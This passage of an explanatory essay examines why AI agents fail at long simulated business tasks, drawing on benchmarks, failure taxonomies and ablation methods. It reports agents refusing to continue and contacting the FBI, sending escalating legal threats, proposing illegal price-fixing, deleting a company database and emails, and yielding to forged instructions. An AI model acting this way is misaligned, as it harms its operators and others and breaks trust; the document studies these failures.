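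But the setting increased both the amount of reasoning and the number of compactions, and either could have lowered the earnings. Long reasoning can do harm by itself, because a model that keeps reasoning about why its Coke isn't selling has more chances to reach the wrong conclusion, such as that the high price is a good strategy. To test the two explanations separately, Andon Labs could keep the setting at Max but delete old reasoning from the window, so that compaction happened no more often than at High. If the earnings recovered, memory would be the better explanation. Andon Labs could also leave the setting at High and force twice as many compactions, which should reproduce the losses if the memory hypothesis is right.

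Compaction can't explain all of Opus 4.8's trouble. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High but earned more, so something else must account for the gap. The money Opus 4.8 lost to fraudulent suppliers is an obvious candidate. The original Vending-Bench study also found that agents' breakdowns did not coincide with their context windows filling up.

### Forgotten or never known

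Memory failures are hard to diagnose because forgetting leaves little trace. When the garden centre's agent promises a customer forty rose bushes on Monday, its context window no longer contains anything about the cancelled delivery. If the manager had never mentioned the cancellation, the agent would make the same promise with the same confidence, and its reasoning would be just as sensible given what it could see.

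In an example from Garg and colleagues, someone claimed in an earlier conversation that fortune cookies come from Los Angeles. When the model was later asked where they come from, its memory system retrieved nothing, and it answered San Francisco. Someone who saw only the question and the answer would not guess that the model had ever received different information.

Asking the agent doesn't help much, as Yue's exchange with OpenClaw showed. Somebody has to look for the fact in the full record from before the compaction, if the scaffold kept one. If the manager's message is there, the garden centre needs a better memory store, or at least a rule that cancelled deliveries go into a file that compaction doesn't touch. If the message isn't there, even an agent with perfect memory would have promised the roses unless somebody told it about the delivery or it asked.

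## The case for weak reasoning over long tasks

An agent can have a note saying that a delivery of roses was cancelled and still promise the roses to a customer. According to the weak-reasoning account, many blunders happen because the agent fails to use information it already has. Even if the chance of such a lapse is small at each step, the chance of at least one grows over a long task. This could explain why a model that answers difficult exam questions fails at running a shop.

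### How small errors compound

Suppose that a job takes n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, so that a slip at one step does not change the odds at the next, the agent completes the job with probability p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. It has even odds of success when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of such a job:

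n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds or fails independently, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, the figure is about 693 steps. The number of steps is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting a step right. When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

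| Steps the agent gets right | Job length at even odds | Job length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short questions hide progress. A rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on such a test, but it makes the longest manageable job ten times longer.

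Real jobs don't fit these assumptions well, because agents can correct many of their errors and others have little effect. A run of Vending-Bench 2, for example, takes at least 3,000 messages. If an error in any one message ruined the run, an agent that was right 99.9 percent of the time would succeed in only 5 percent of runs. Recent models usually make money on the benchmark, so they must either be far more accurate than 99.9 percent or make plenty of errors that don't ruin the run.

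Errors also cluster. An agent that misunderstands how deliveries work will probably get every delivery wrong, while one that understands them will get nearly all of them right. If an agent makes no mistakes in half of its runs and gets 98 percent of steps right in the other half, its average accuracy is 99 percent. The formula then predicts a 13 percent chance of completing 200 steps, but the agent would complete them about 51 percent of the time, because all the errors fall in the bad runs. If one error makes the next more likely, however, long jobs go worse than the formula predicts.

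### The first Vending-Bench

Errors clustered heavily in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first version of Andon Labs' simulation. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the company, wanted a job in which each task was easy and only the length made it hard. As in Vending-Bench 2, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day, but it had at most 2,000 messages to build up cash and stock. Another language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a second agent played a human helper who stocked the machine and collected the cash. The main agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save anything in a scratchpad and two databases.

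The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the job worked for five hours and ended with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in one of its runs.

That run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods came later that day, so the helper had nothing to stock and reported an error. The agent could have waited, but it treated the error as a system failure. It also believed that ten days without a sale would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to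 report an "automated cyber financial crime". It still had $476 when the software prompted it to carry on, but it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but later noticed the date on an email, worked out that the goods had arrived and made some sales.

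Missing knowledge played a part in the first error, since a shopkeeper learns from experience what time deliveries come. But the agent could easily have found out by waiting for the email that would tell it the goods were in stock, or by checking the inventory again that evening. The business failed because the agent never questioned its first explanation. Forgetting doesn't explain the error, because the agent acted on the delivery date, so it must have remembered it. Trained helpfulness doesn't explain it either, because refusing every request to continue isn't agreeable behavior.

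### Testing the memory explanation

To check whether these breakdowns were related to the agents' memory, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its 30,000-token history filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

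The data are too thin to support this. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from one run rather than five. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full histories cause breakdowns, because both dates count simulated days, and a model that does little each day would tend to reach both late.

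The comparison also tests mainly for one kind of memory problem, confusion caused by long inputs. That confusion should start while the history is still growing, whereas forgetting should cause trouble some time after the history is full, once old orders and suppliers' details have begun to drop out of it. On average, seven of the nine models did stop selling after the history was full. Only Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro typically broke down too early for forgetting to be the cause.

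Backlund and Petersson also ran a better test, in which they let GPT-4o mini keep 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. It did worse with more history, but it should have done better if forgetting caused its failures. However, they tested only one small model, with five runs per setting. At 30,000 tokens just two of the five runs ended with a gain, so a little luck could have changed the order. The transcripts are better evidence against forgetting than these statistics, because they show agents misinterpreting emails they had recently read.

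Researchers also draw the line between memory and reasoning in different places. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count limited working memory as a reasoning failure in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They note that old information disrupts a model's recall of newer updates far more than it does a person's. An agent with this weakness could have both "order placed" and "order delivered" in its context window and act on the wrong one. A larger memory would not help and might make the problem worse.

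### Failing with the facts and the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives a model the knowledge and the plan it needs. They provided a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

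The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so their errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with prepared answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models tested were still almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, whatever their size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training is predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

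Self-conditioning may help explain the attempt to contact the FBI, since the emergency notices already in the agent's history would have made another one more likely. It would also explain why GPT-4o mini did better with a shorter history, which contained fewer of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues got a similar improvement by giving a model only its most recent turns, although this works only when the model needs nothing from earlier ones. They also examined records of failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They concede that it is hard to judge objectively which steps were correct.

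Reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Even very large models failed without it once they had to add more than about six numbers, but GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

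Sinha and colleagues describe these as failures of execution rather than reasoning, because the model has a plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. Their experiment therefore supports only part of the weak-reasoning account. It shows that having the facts and a plan is not enough, but it doesn't test whether a model can make the plan, which an agent running a shop also has to do.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested models on a job that requires more judgement, finding the cause of a fault in a cloud computing system. They gave the models the alerts that the fault had set off and a map of how the system's parts depend on each other, so that they could blame errors on the models' reasoning and not on their search for data. Across 48,000 simulated cases, the researchers identified 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predict whether the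 final diagnosis is correct.

Models can also work out the right choice and then make a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test of this "knowing-doing gap" in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The test used UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method for problems like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always uses the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, so UCB adds a bonus to each machine's average payout and picks the machine with the highest total. The bonus is larger for machines the player has rarely tried.

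The researchers asked the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They compared its scores with the true ones to measure what it knew. They then counted its choice as optimal if that option had the highest score of all, and as greedy if it had the highest score only among the options the model had already tried. They found that the model could know which option was best and still not choose it.

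Neither missing knowledge nor lost memory can explain a wrong choice made right after a correct calculation. But a disposition could, because a model with a strong tendency to repeat what has worked would calculate the scores correctly and then ignore them, much as Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might be illegal and later proposed it anyway. The gap between calculation and choice shows that the model isn't using its knowledge, but it doesn't show why.

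### Consistent and random errors

If an agent is unsteady, it should fail differently each time it repeats a task, and sometimes not fail at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose an agent should order 10 crates of cola. If it orders 7 every time, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it orders 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average squared error is still 9, but the average order is correct, so the error is all variance. If it alternates between 6 and 12, the average order is 9, and the average squared error is 10, made up of a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total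 error, 90 percent in this last case, the error-incoherence.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models answer the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and also tested models on repeated programming tasks. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error was random. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. A much larger share of the error was random in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

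This result favours unsteadiness over the other explanations, because missing knowledge and trained dispositions should often produce consistent errors. An agent that wrongly believes staging and live systems have separate storage will tend to make the same mistake each time, and so will one trained to go along with requests. But a model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, so random errors on a science exam may come from ignorance as much as from poor reasoning.

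Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the random share of those errors did not always shrink. In the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent on easy questions as the models grew and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Both bias (consistent error) and variance (random error) fell, but bias fell faster on the hardest questions. Averaging several answers reduces the random part, but an agent can't delete files or pay a supplier several times and average the results.

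Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that bias would dominate in models whose training rewarded the wrong thing. They did not test this case, because all their tasks had clear targets. Claude Opus 5's cartels in Vending-Bench 2 may be an example of it.

### Long simulations in 2026

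Newer models are far more capable than the ones in the first Vending-Bench, but most that researchers have tested still do badly at long simulated jobs. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of an invented software company for 500 simulated days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and it has to infer what customers want from sales records, cancellations and complaints. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and the economy goes through cycles.

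Sixteen models tried this three times each, and only three models had a run that finished above $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A program that followed fixed rules and used no language model made $15.8 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results illustrate unsteadiness. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, although it had the same instructions and the simulation used the same random seed, which keeps chance events as similar as possible from run to run. The company's market was no harder to understand in those runs, but the model made different choices, some of them ruinous.

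The agents' defeat by fixed rules is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the best version of the rules by trying many in the simulator. The rules therefore reflected experience that the agents lacked, so missing knowledge could explain the defeat. Lost memory may also have contributed, because the researchers' software erased the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. Length alone wasn't the problem, since no model they tested over just 50 days finished with more cash than it started with.

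*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, because its rule-based program used only information that the agents could also see. An agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, choosing from 1,372 products and supplying all the machines from one warehouse. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales from real machines. Their program used standard stock-control methods, including one from a 1951 paper, and the models' training data very likely covered these methods.

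The program turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models never beat it. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 148,000, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 134,000, Claude Sonnet 5.5 103,000 and Kimi K3 92,000. All four made a profit, so they had some competence, but they did much worse than some well-known formulas.

Some of their mistakes are hard to blame on missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 often left machines empty while suitable products sat in the warehouse, although a daily report listed the stock in every machine. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. The last order included 80 more units of a product that had not sold at all during that period, although the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine, a day after the previous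 visit.

GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. The software rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. The agent may have failed to draw a general lesson, or it may have lost the earlier episode through compaction. Shi and colleagues warn that their examples don't show how common such mistakes are or what causes them.

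The agents also didn't clearly improve with practice. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changing conditions may explain some of this, as the researchers acknowledge. But an agent held back mainly by unfamiliarity with its market should do better after five months of sales data.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

People who expect AI to keep improving can argue that these failures are temporary, and some evidence supports them. Reasoning eliminated self-conditioning in the running-total task, and GPT-6.1 Sol easily beat a program the other four models could not match. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of job a model can manage, so modest improvements can have large effects.

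But this reply implies that weak reasoning was the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same instructions and tools as the other models, and it could not see customer demand either. If a better model can succeed under those conditions, missing facts that no amount of intelligence could provide do not explain why the others failed. GPT-6.1 Sol may well have gathered more information, since it used its tools about 3,950 times per run while the others averaged between 517 and 2,118. But nobody told it to look more often, and deciding what to find out is part of reasoning well.

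Defenders of the missing-knowledge account can answer, as they would about Luna's shop, that GPT-6.1 Sol's success in a simulation doesn't show that it would succeed in a real business. The newer model may also know more about retail, or its training may have made it more persistent, so better reasoning may not be its only advantage.

Better models may not fail less often, because people will give them longer and harder work. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will fail about half the time on a 69-step job, and one that gets 99.9 percent right will fail just as often on a 693-step job.

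## How the cause of a failure can be established

Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have reasoned badly while trying to make a profit, or it may have been competently trying to please its customers. A theorem about inferring an agent's goals from its behavior implies that observation alone can't establish which explanation is correct, however long it continues.

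### One discount, four sets of aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a computer could learn what people want by observing them. They divide an agent into three parts. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each situation. The policy, π, is what the agent does in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's intelligence, along with its biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

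Suppose a can of cola costs the shop $1 and sells for $3, or for $2 with a discount. A customer who would pay either price asks for the discount, and the agent gives it. The shop makes $1 when it could have made $2. At least four descriptions of the agent fit what it did:

| What the agent values | Value of full price | Value of discount | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 2 | 1 | Takes the option it values less |
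| The customer's pleasure | 0 | 1 | Takes the option it values more |
| Losing money | −2 | −1 | Takes the option it values more |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Gives the discount regardless |

The same reasoning applies to everything the agent does. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

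In these terms, an agent's wish to please people belongs to the reward function, while missing knowledge, lost memory and weak reasoning belong to the planner. Behaviour alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish trained helpfulness from the other three causes. If helpfulness is a blind habit rather than a wish, it also belongs to the planner, and the theorem doesn't cover distinctions within the planner.

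Choosing the simplest description does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair of planner and reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function produces the opposite pair and adds almost nothing to the program's length. In the table, this change turns an agent that wants profit and chooses badly into one that wants losses and chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true description of a person is longer than some absurd ones because it has to include the exact size of every bias.

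Yet people judge each other's aims and errors every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions. For a shopkeeping agent, two modest ones go a long way:

- Telling the agent a fact changes what it believes and leaves what it values unchanged.
- An agent that can do a calculation in one conversation can do it in another, if the numbers are equally clear.

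Suppose the agent sells the cola for 50 cents, and somebody tells it that each can costs $1. If it then raises the price, the first assumption implies that it wanted a profit but didn't know the cost. If it doesn't, and it can subtract 100 from 50 when asked, the second assumption makes weak reasoning unlikely, so it probably has some other aim or habit. Neither assumption is always true. For example, an agent may raise the price because it takes the information as a hint that its employer wants higher prices.

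The theorem also matters less to someone who only wants the discounts to stop. An experiment can show which change would make Claudius behave differently, even if nobody knows what Claudius values. Developers also have evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, because they know how they trained the model and can alter its activations directly, as Anthropic did with sycophancy.

### What people meant to do

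The study of human error depends on similar assumptions. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a buyer means to order 40 crates and types 400. In a lapse, the person forgets something they meant to do. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule.

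Lapses match the memory account well. Slips match some cases of weak reasoning, such as the models that knew how to keep a running total but still got the sum wrong. Reason's category of mistakes is less useful here, because a plan can be wrong through either ignorance or poor reasoning. He separated people who misapply a familiar rule from people who must improvise without one, but his classes don't distinguish improvised plans that fail through ignorance from those that fail through poor reasoning.

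Claude Opus 5's price-fixing looks like a violation rather than a mistake, since it had noted that the practice might be illegal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" from agents that "fail competently" while pursuing their own goals.

Reason's scheme has no class for trained helpfulness, because it classifies acts, and one disposition can produce several kinds of act. When Claudius resumed its discounts, it committed a violation if it remembered its decision to stop them and a lapse if it had forgotten. When it accepted the forged board papers, it made a mistake if it believed them. An eagerness to agree could have caused both the violation and the mistake.

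An investigator can't use the classes without knowing what the person intended. A pilot can usually say which switch she meant to press. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the reasoning it logged before it acted.

### Labels for failed runs

Several research groups have built schemes for classifying the failures of AI agents. A person or a language model reads the log of a failed run, assigns the failure to a class and often marks the step where the run went wrong.

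MAST, a scheme for systems in which several agents work together, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same label to 91 percent of runs and would be expected to agree on 20 percent by chance, kappa is 0.71 divided by 0.80, or about 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

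The Who&When dataset, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), marks the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed runs but does not classify the failures. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time.

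*AgentDebug* sorts errors by the part of the agent that produced them: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It found the decisive step 17 percent more accurately than the best rival method, and its feedback raised the agents' task success rate by a relative 26 percent. This improvement is evidence that the diagnoses were useful, but it doesn't show whether an agent needed a missing fact or a better plan, because feedback on an error may supply both at once.

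Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, labelled 170 failed runs using nine classes of failure. In each run, they marked the first failure from which the agent did not recover and gave it exactly one class. They distinguish between an agent that departs from a correct plan and one that makes a wrong plan, which is close to Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.89. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that, on an earlier set of 115 runs, the AgentRx software found the critical step 23.6 percentage points more often than a language model with an ordinary prompt.

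The shares that Barke and colleagues give for each group of runs imply that agents misread a tool's output in about 31 percent of all failures, departed from their instructions or plan in about 24 percent, and lacked information needed to complete the request in about 12 percent. Missing knowledge may cause more failures than the last figure suggests, because an agent may misread a tool's output when it doesn't know how the company's systems work, and that failure would be labeled only as a misreading.

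*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) presents the newest of these schemes, which has ten classes. Four concern reasoning: using the wrong context, lacking context, overlooking context and not following instructions. The others cover stopping too early, carrying on too long, repetition and various faults in using tools. The paper's software, AgentScope, breaks a log into steps and has a language model check for each class separately.

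To test AgentScope, the researchers took successful runs and planted a fault in each that made the task fail, such as a repeated step or an ignored instruction. This gave them 303 failures with known causes. AgentScope found the exact step in 28 to 35 percent of these and the right class of fault in 42 to 46 percent. The class counted as right if any class AgentScope proposed matched the planted fault. A language model given the whole log and the list of classes found the step in 2 to 4 percent and the class in 18 to 21 percent. On Who&When, AgentScope found the exact step in 22 to 38 percent of runs.

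Planting a fault is a better way to establish the cause of a failure than guessing at it afterwards. But the researchers planted only faults from their own list, so the test can't reveal a cause missing from that list.

### Where excessive compliance ends up

None of these five schemes has a class for an agent that goes along with people too readily. A labeller who meets such a case has to put it somewhere else:

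| Scheme | Where the case would probably go |
|---|---|
| MAST | Poor checking, or misalignment between agents if the other party is also an agent |
| Who&When | Nowhere, since it marks only the agent and the step |
| AgentDebug | Planning or reflection |
| AgentRx | Departing from instructions, if they forbade the favour. Otherwise, misreading what the user wanted. |
| AgentScope | Not following instructions, or using the wrong context |

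The forged minutes that persuaded Claudius to give everything away exactly fit Bi and colleagues' definition of wrong context, which is irrelevant, invalid or misleading material that leads to a bad result. Under AgentScope, the case would then count as a reasoning failure. But if the labeller thought Claudius lacked the information to check the minutes, it would count as insufficient context, which sounds like missing knowledge. Neither label records that the agents had already called the minutes a probable fabrication.

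Something similar happened when *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to groups of agents estimating probabilities. In one case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which the paper classified as communication breakdown. In another, the group settled on a midpoint, which did not fit any single MAST category. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, attributes the failures in about 10,000 runs to deficient skills, such as self-correction and policy adherence. An agent that can follow a policy but gives in to a friendly customer would count as lacking policy adherence. The six clusters of Albayaydh and colleagues cover giving in only under safety failures, and only when somebody is deliberately attacking the agent.

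One scheme for classifying failures in debates between agents includes the label "sycophancy". In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy very rare in their failed debates, but found premature consensus, in which the agents agree before checking the answer, in 71 percent of them. A debate in which an agent gives up a right answer to fit in with the others could easily be labelled premature consensus instead.

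So the counts from these schemes are not evidence that trained helpfulness rarely causes failures. It is missing from the results largely because the schemes don't list it.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

High agreement between labellers shows that they apply a scheme in the same way, not that the class they chose was the cause of the failure. Three people with the same checklist could all label Claudius's discounts as a departure from instructions, giving a kappa of 1, and still not know why Claudius departed from them.

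Agreement also isn't always high. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had properly grounded what they told each other, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.398. Pitre and colleagues allowed several labels per debate and measured the labels annotators shared as a fraction of all the labels any of them used. This overlap was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones.

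Language models that act as judges have the same difficulty. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models the same final answers and the correct ones, and the models sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. In about 75 percent of the failures in that study, the system produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message.

The schemes also differ in what they try to identify. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. *Aegis* (2025) takes the first subtask that the agent failed. Bi and colleagues take the error that best explains the bad outcome, wherever it occurs in the run. In one Who&When run that Barke and colleagues examined, an agent had trouble with a web browser, and the agent in charge recovered by switching to a file tool. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Who&When marks the browser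 trouble as the error, while Barke and colleagues mark the made-up path.

This accounts for some of the low scores. Bi and colleagues found that when AgentScope ran on GPT-5.1, many of its wrong answers on Who&When identified a later step in the same chain of errors. On the dataset's shorter runs, its answer was within three steps of the marked step 64 to 78 percent of the time.

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both the successful and the failed debates. The main difference was that 94 percent of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from an earlier error, compared with 37 percent of the successful ones. A researcher who looked only at the failed debates might have blamed the reasoning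 errors.

### Why not ask the agent

The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and Summer Yue's emails later confessed, but their confessions were weak evidence of what had gone wrong. A model explains its earlier actions from the record of what it did, much as an outsider would, and it may agree with whatever explanation the questioner suggests.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on choices between gambles, in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

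A researcher can measure how reliable an agent's explanations are by planting the cause of a mistake and then asking several copies of the agent about it. The researcher suggests the real cause to some copies and a false one to others. If the copies accept both equally often, their explanations carry no information about the cause. Reasoning that the agent logged before it acted is better evidence, because nobody had yet asked it to explain itself. The log may still omit what actually led to the decision. Explanations are still a good source of ideas about what to test.

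### Changing one thing and running the task again

A better method is to change one suspected cause, hold the rest fixed and run the task again. The change is different for each of the four explanations.

- For missing knowledge, put the fact in the agent's text, in a plain sentence, just before it has to decide.
- For trained helpfulness, tell the agent that it may refuse, reward it for something other than approval, or turn down the sycophancy in its activations.
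- For lost memory, keep the full record in the context window, or keep the important line out of reach of compaction.
- For weak reasoning, let the model reason for longer, or give it a worked-out plan.

Researchers have already made some of these changes separately, for example by supplying the missing preference or the plan. The method also requires making them in combination. Since each of the four changes can be present or absent, there are 16 versions of the task.

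Agents also behave differently from run to run, so each version must be run many times. If an agent fails 80 times out of 100 without a change and 60 out of 100 with it, the drop of 20 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. With only 20 runs of each, the margin would be about 28 points, and the drop could easily be luck. Repeating long tasks is expensive. Researchers can save money by storing the agent's complete record from just before the mistake and restarting it from there each time, which also ensures that every run faces the same situation.

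Pitre and colleagues compared different versions of their debates on the same questions, changing one feature at a time. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent, while increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. Missing information was therefore a major cause of failure on those questions. The error labels alone would not have suggested this, since errors in using tools and evidence were about equally common in failed and successful debates, and a group without evidence can be wrong without misusing any.

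### An invented example

Suppose that an agent running a shop keeps selling metal cubes below cost. Researchers suspect that it doesn't know the cost and that it is too eager to please. They run the same sale many times, with these invented results:

| What the researchers change | Sales below cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| They tell the agent the cost | 60% |
| They make it more willing to refuse | 50% |
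| Both | 10% |

The amount of improvement attributed to each change depends on which one the researchers make first. If they supply the fact first, failures fall by 20 points, and changing the disposition then reduces them by another 50. If they change the disposition first, failures fall by 30 points, and supplying the fact then reduces them by another 40.

| Order | Credit to the fact | Credit to the disposition |
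|---|---|---|
| Fact first | 80 − 60 = 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Disposition first | 50 − 10 = 40 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Average | 30 | 40 |

Averaging over the orders is a standard way to share out credit, known as the Shapley value after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It attributes 30 points of the 70-point improvement to the fact and 40 to the disposition. But the larger share does not make the disposition the cause, or even the main cause. Two laboratories could reach different conclusions, both correct, because they tested different agents. A laboratory whose agents already know the cost might find that willingness to refuse matters most. If the agents are already firm, it might find that knowing the cost removes most of the remaining failures.

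The difficulty goes deeper than sharing out credit. Imagine that the researchers could replay every run exactly, with only the chosen change, and that neither change ever spoils a sale that would have gone well. The four percentages would still fit quite different sets of individual failures. Out of 100 runs, two possibilities are:

| What would have prevented the failure | First possibility | Second possibility |
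|---|---|---|
| Only the fact | 20 runs | 0 runs |
| Only the change of disposition | 30 runs | 10 runs |
| Either one alone | 0 runs | 20 runs |
| Nothing less than both | 20 runs | 40 runs |
| Not even both | 10 runs | 10 runs |

If either change alone would have prevented the failure, the failure needed both faults, as the PocketOS deletion did. If preventing it would have taken both changes together, each fault was enough to cause it. For example, an agent that doesn't know the cost will sell too cheaply however firm it is, and one that gives in easily will sell too cheaply even if it knows the cost. Neither kind of failure has a single cause. The percentages do show that at least 20 of the 100 runs needed both changes, so a researcher who only tried each change separately would have missed those runs.

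The last 10 runs may be due to lost memory, weak reasoning or something nobody has thought of.

### When one change does two things

All this assumes that each change affects only its intended cause, but few changes are that precise. Telling an agent the cost of a cube also reminds it that costs matter. An agent told that it may refuse can infer that there is something to refuse. Longer reasoning may cause more compaction, and a model with a fuller memory sees more of its own past errors. Replacing the model with a better one affects all the possible causes at once.

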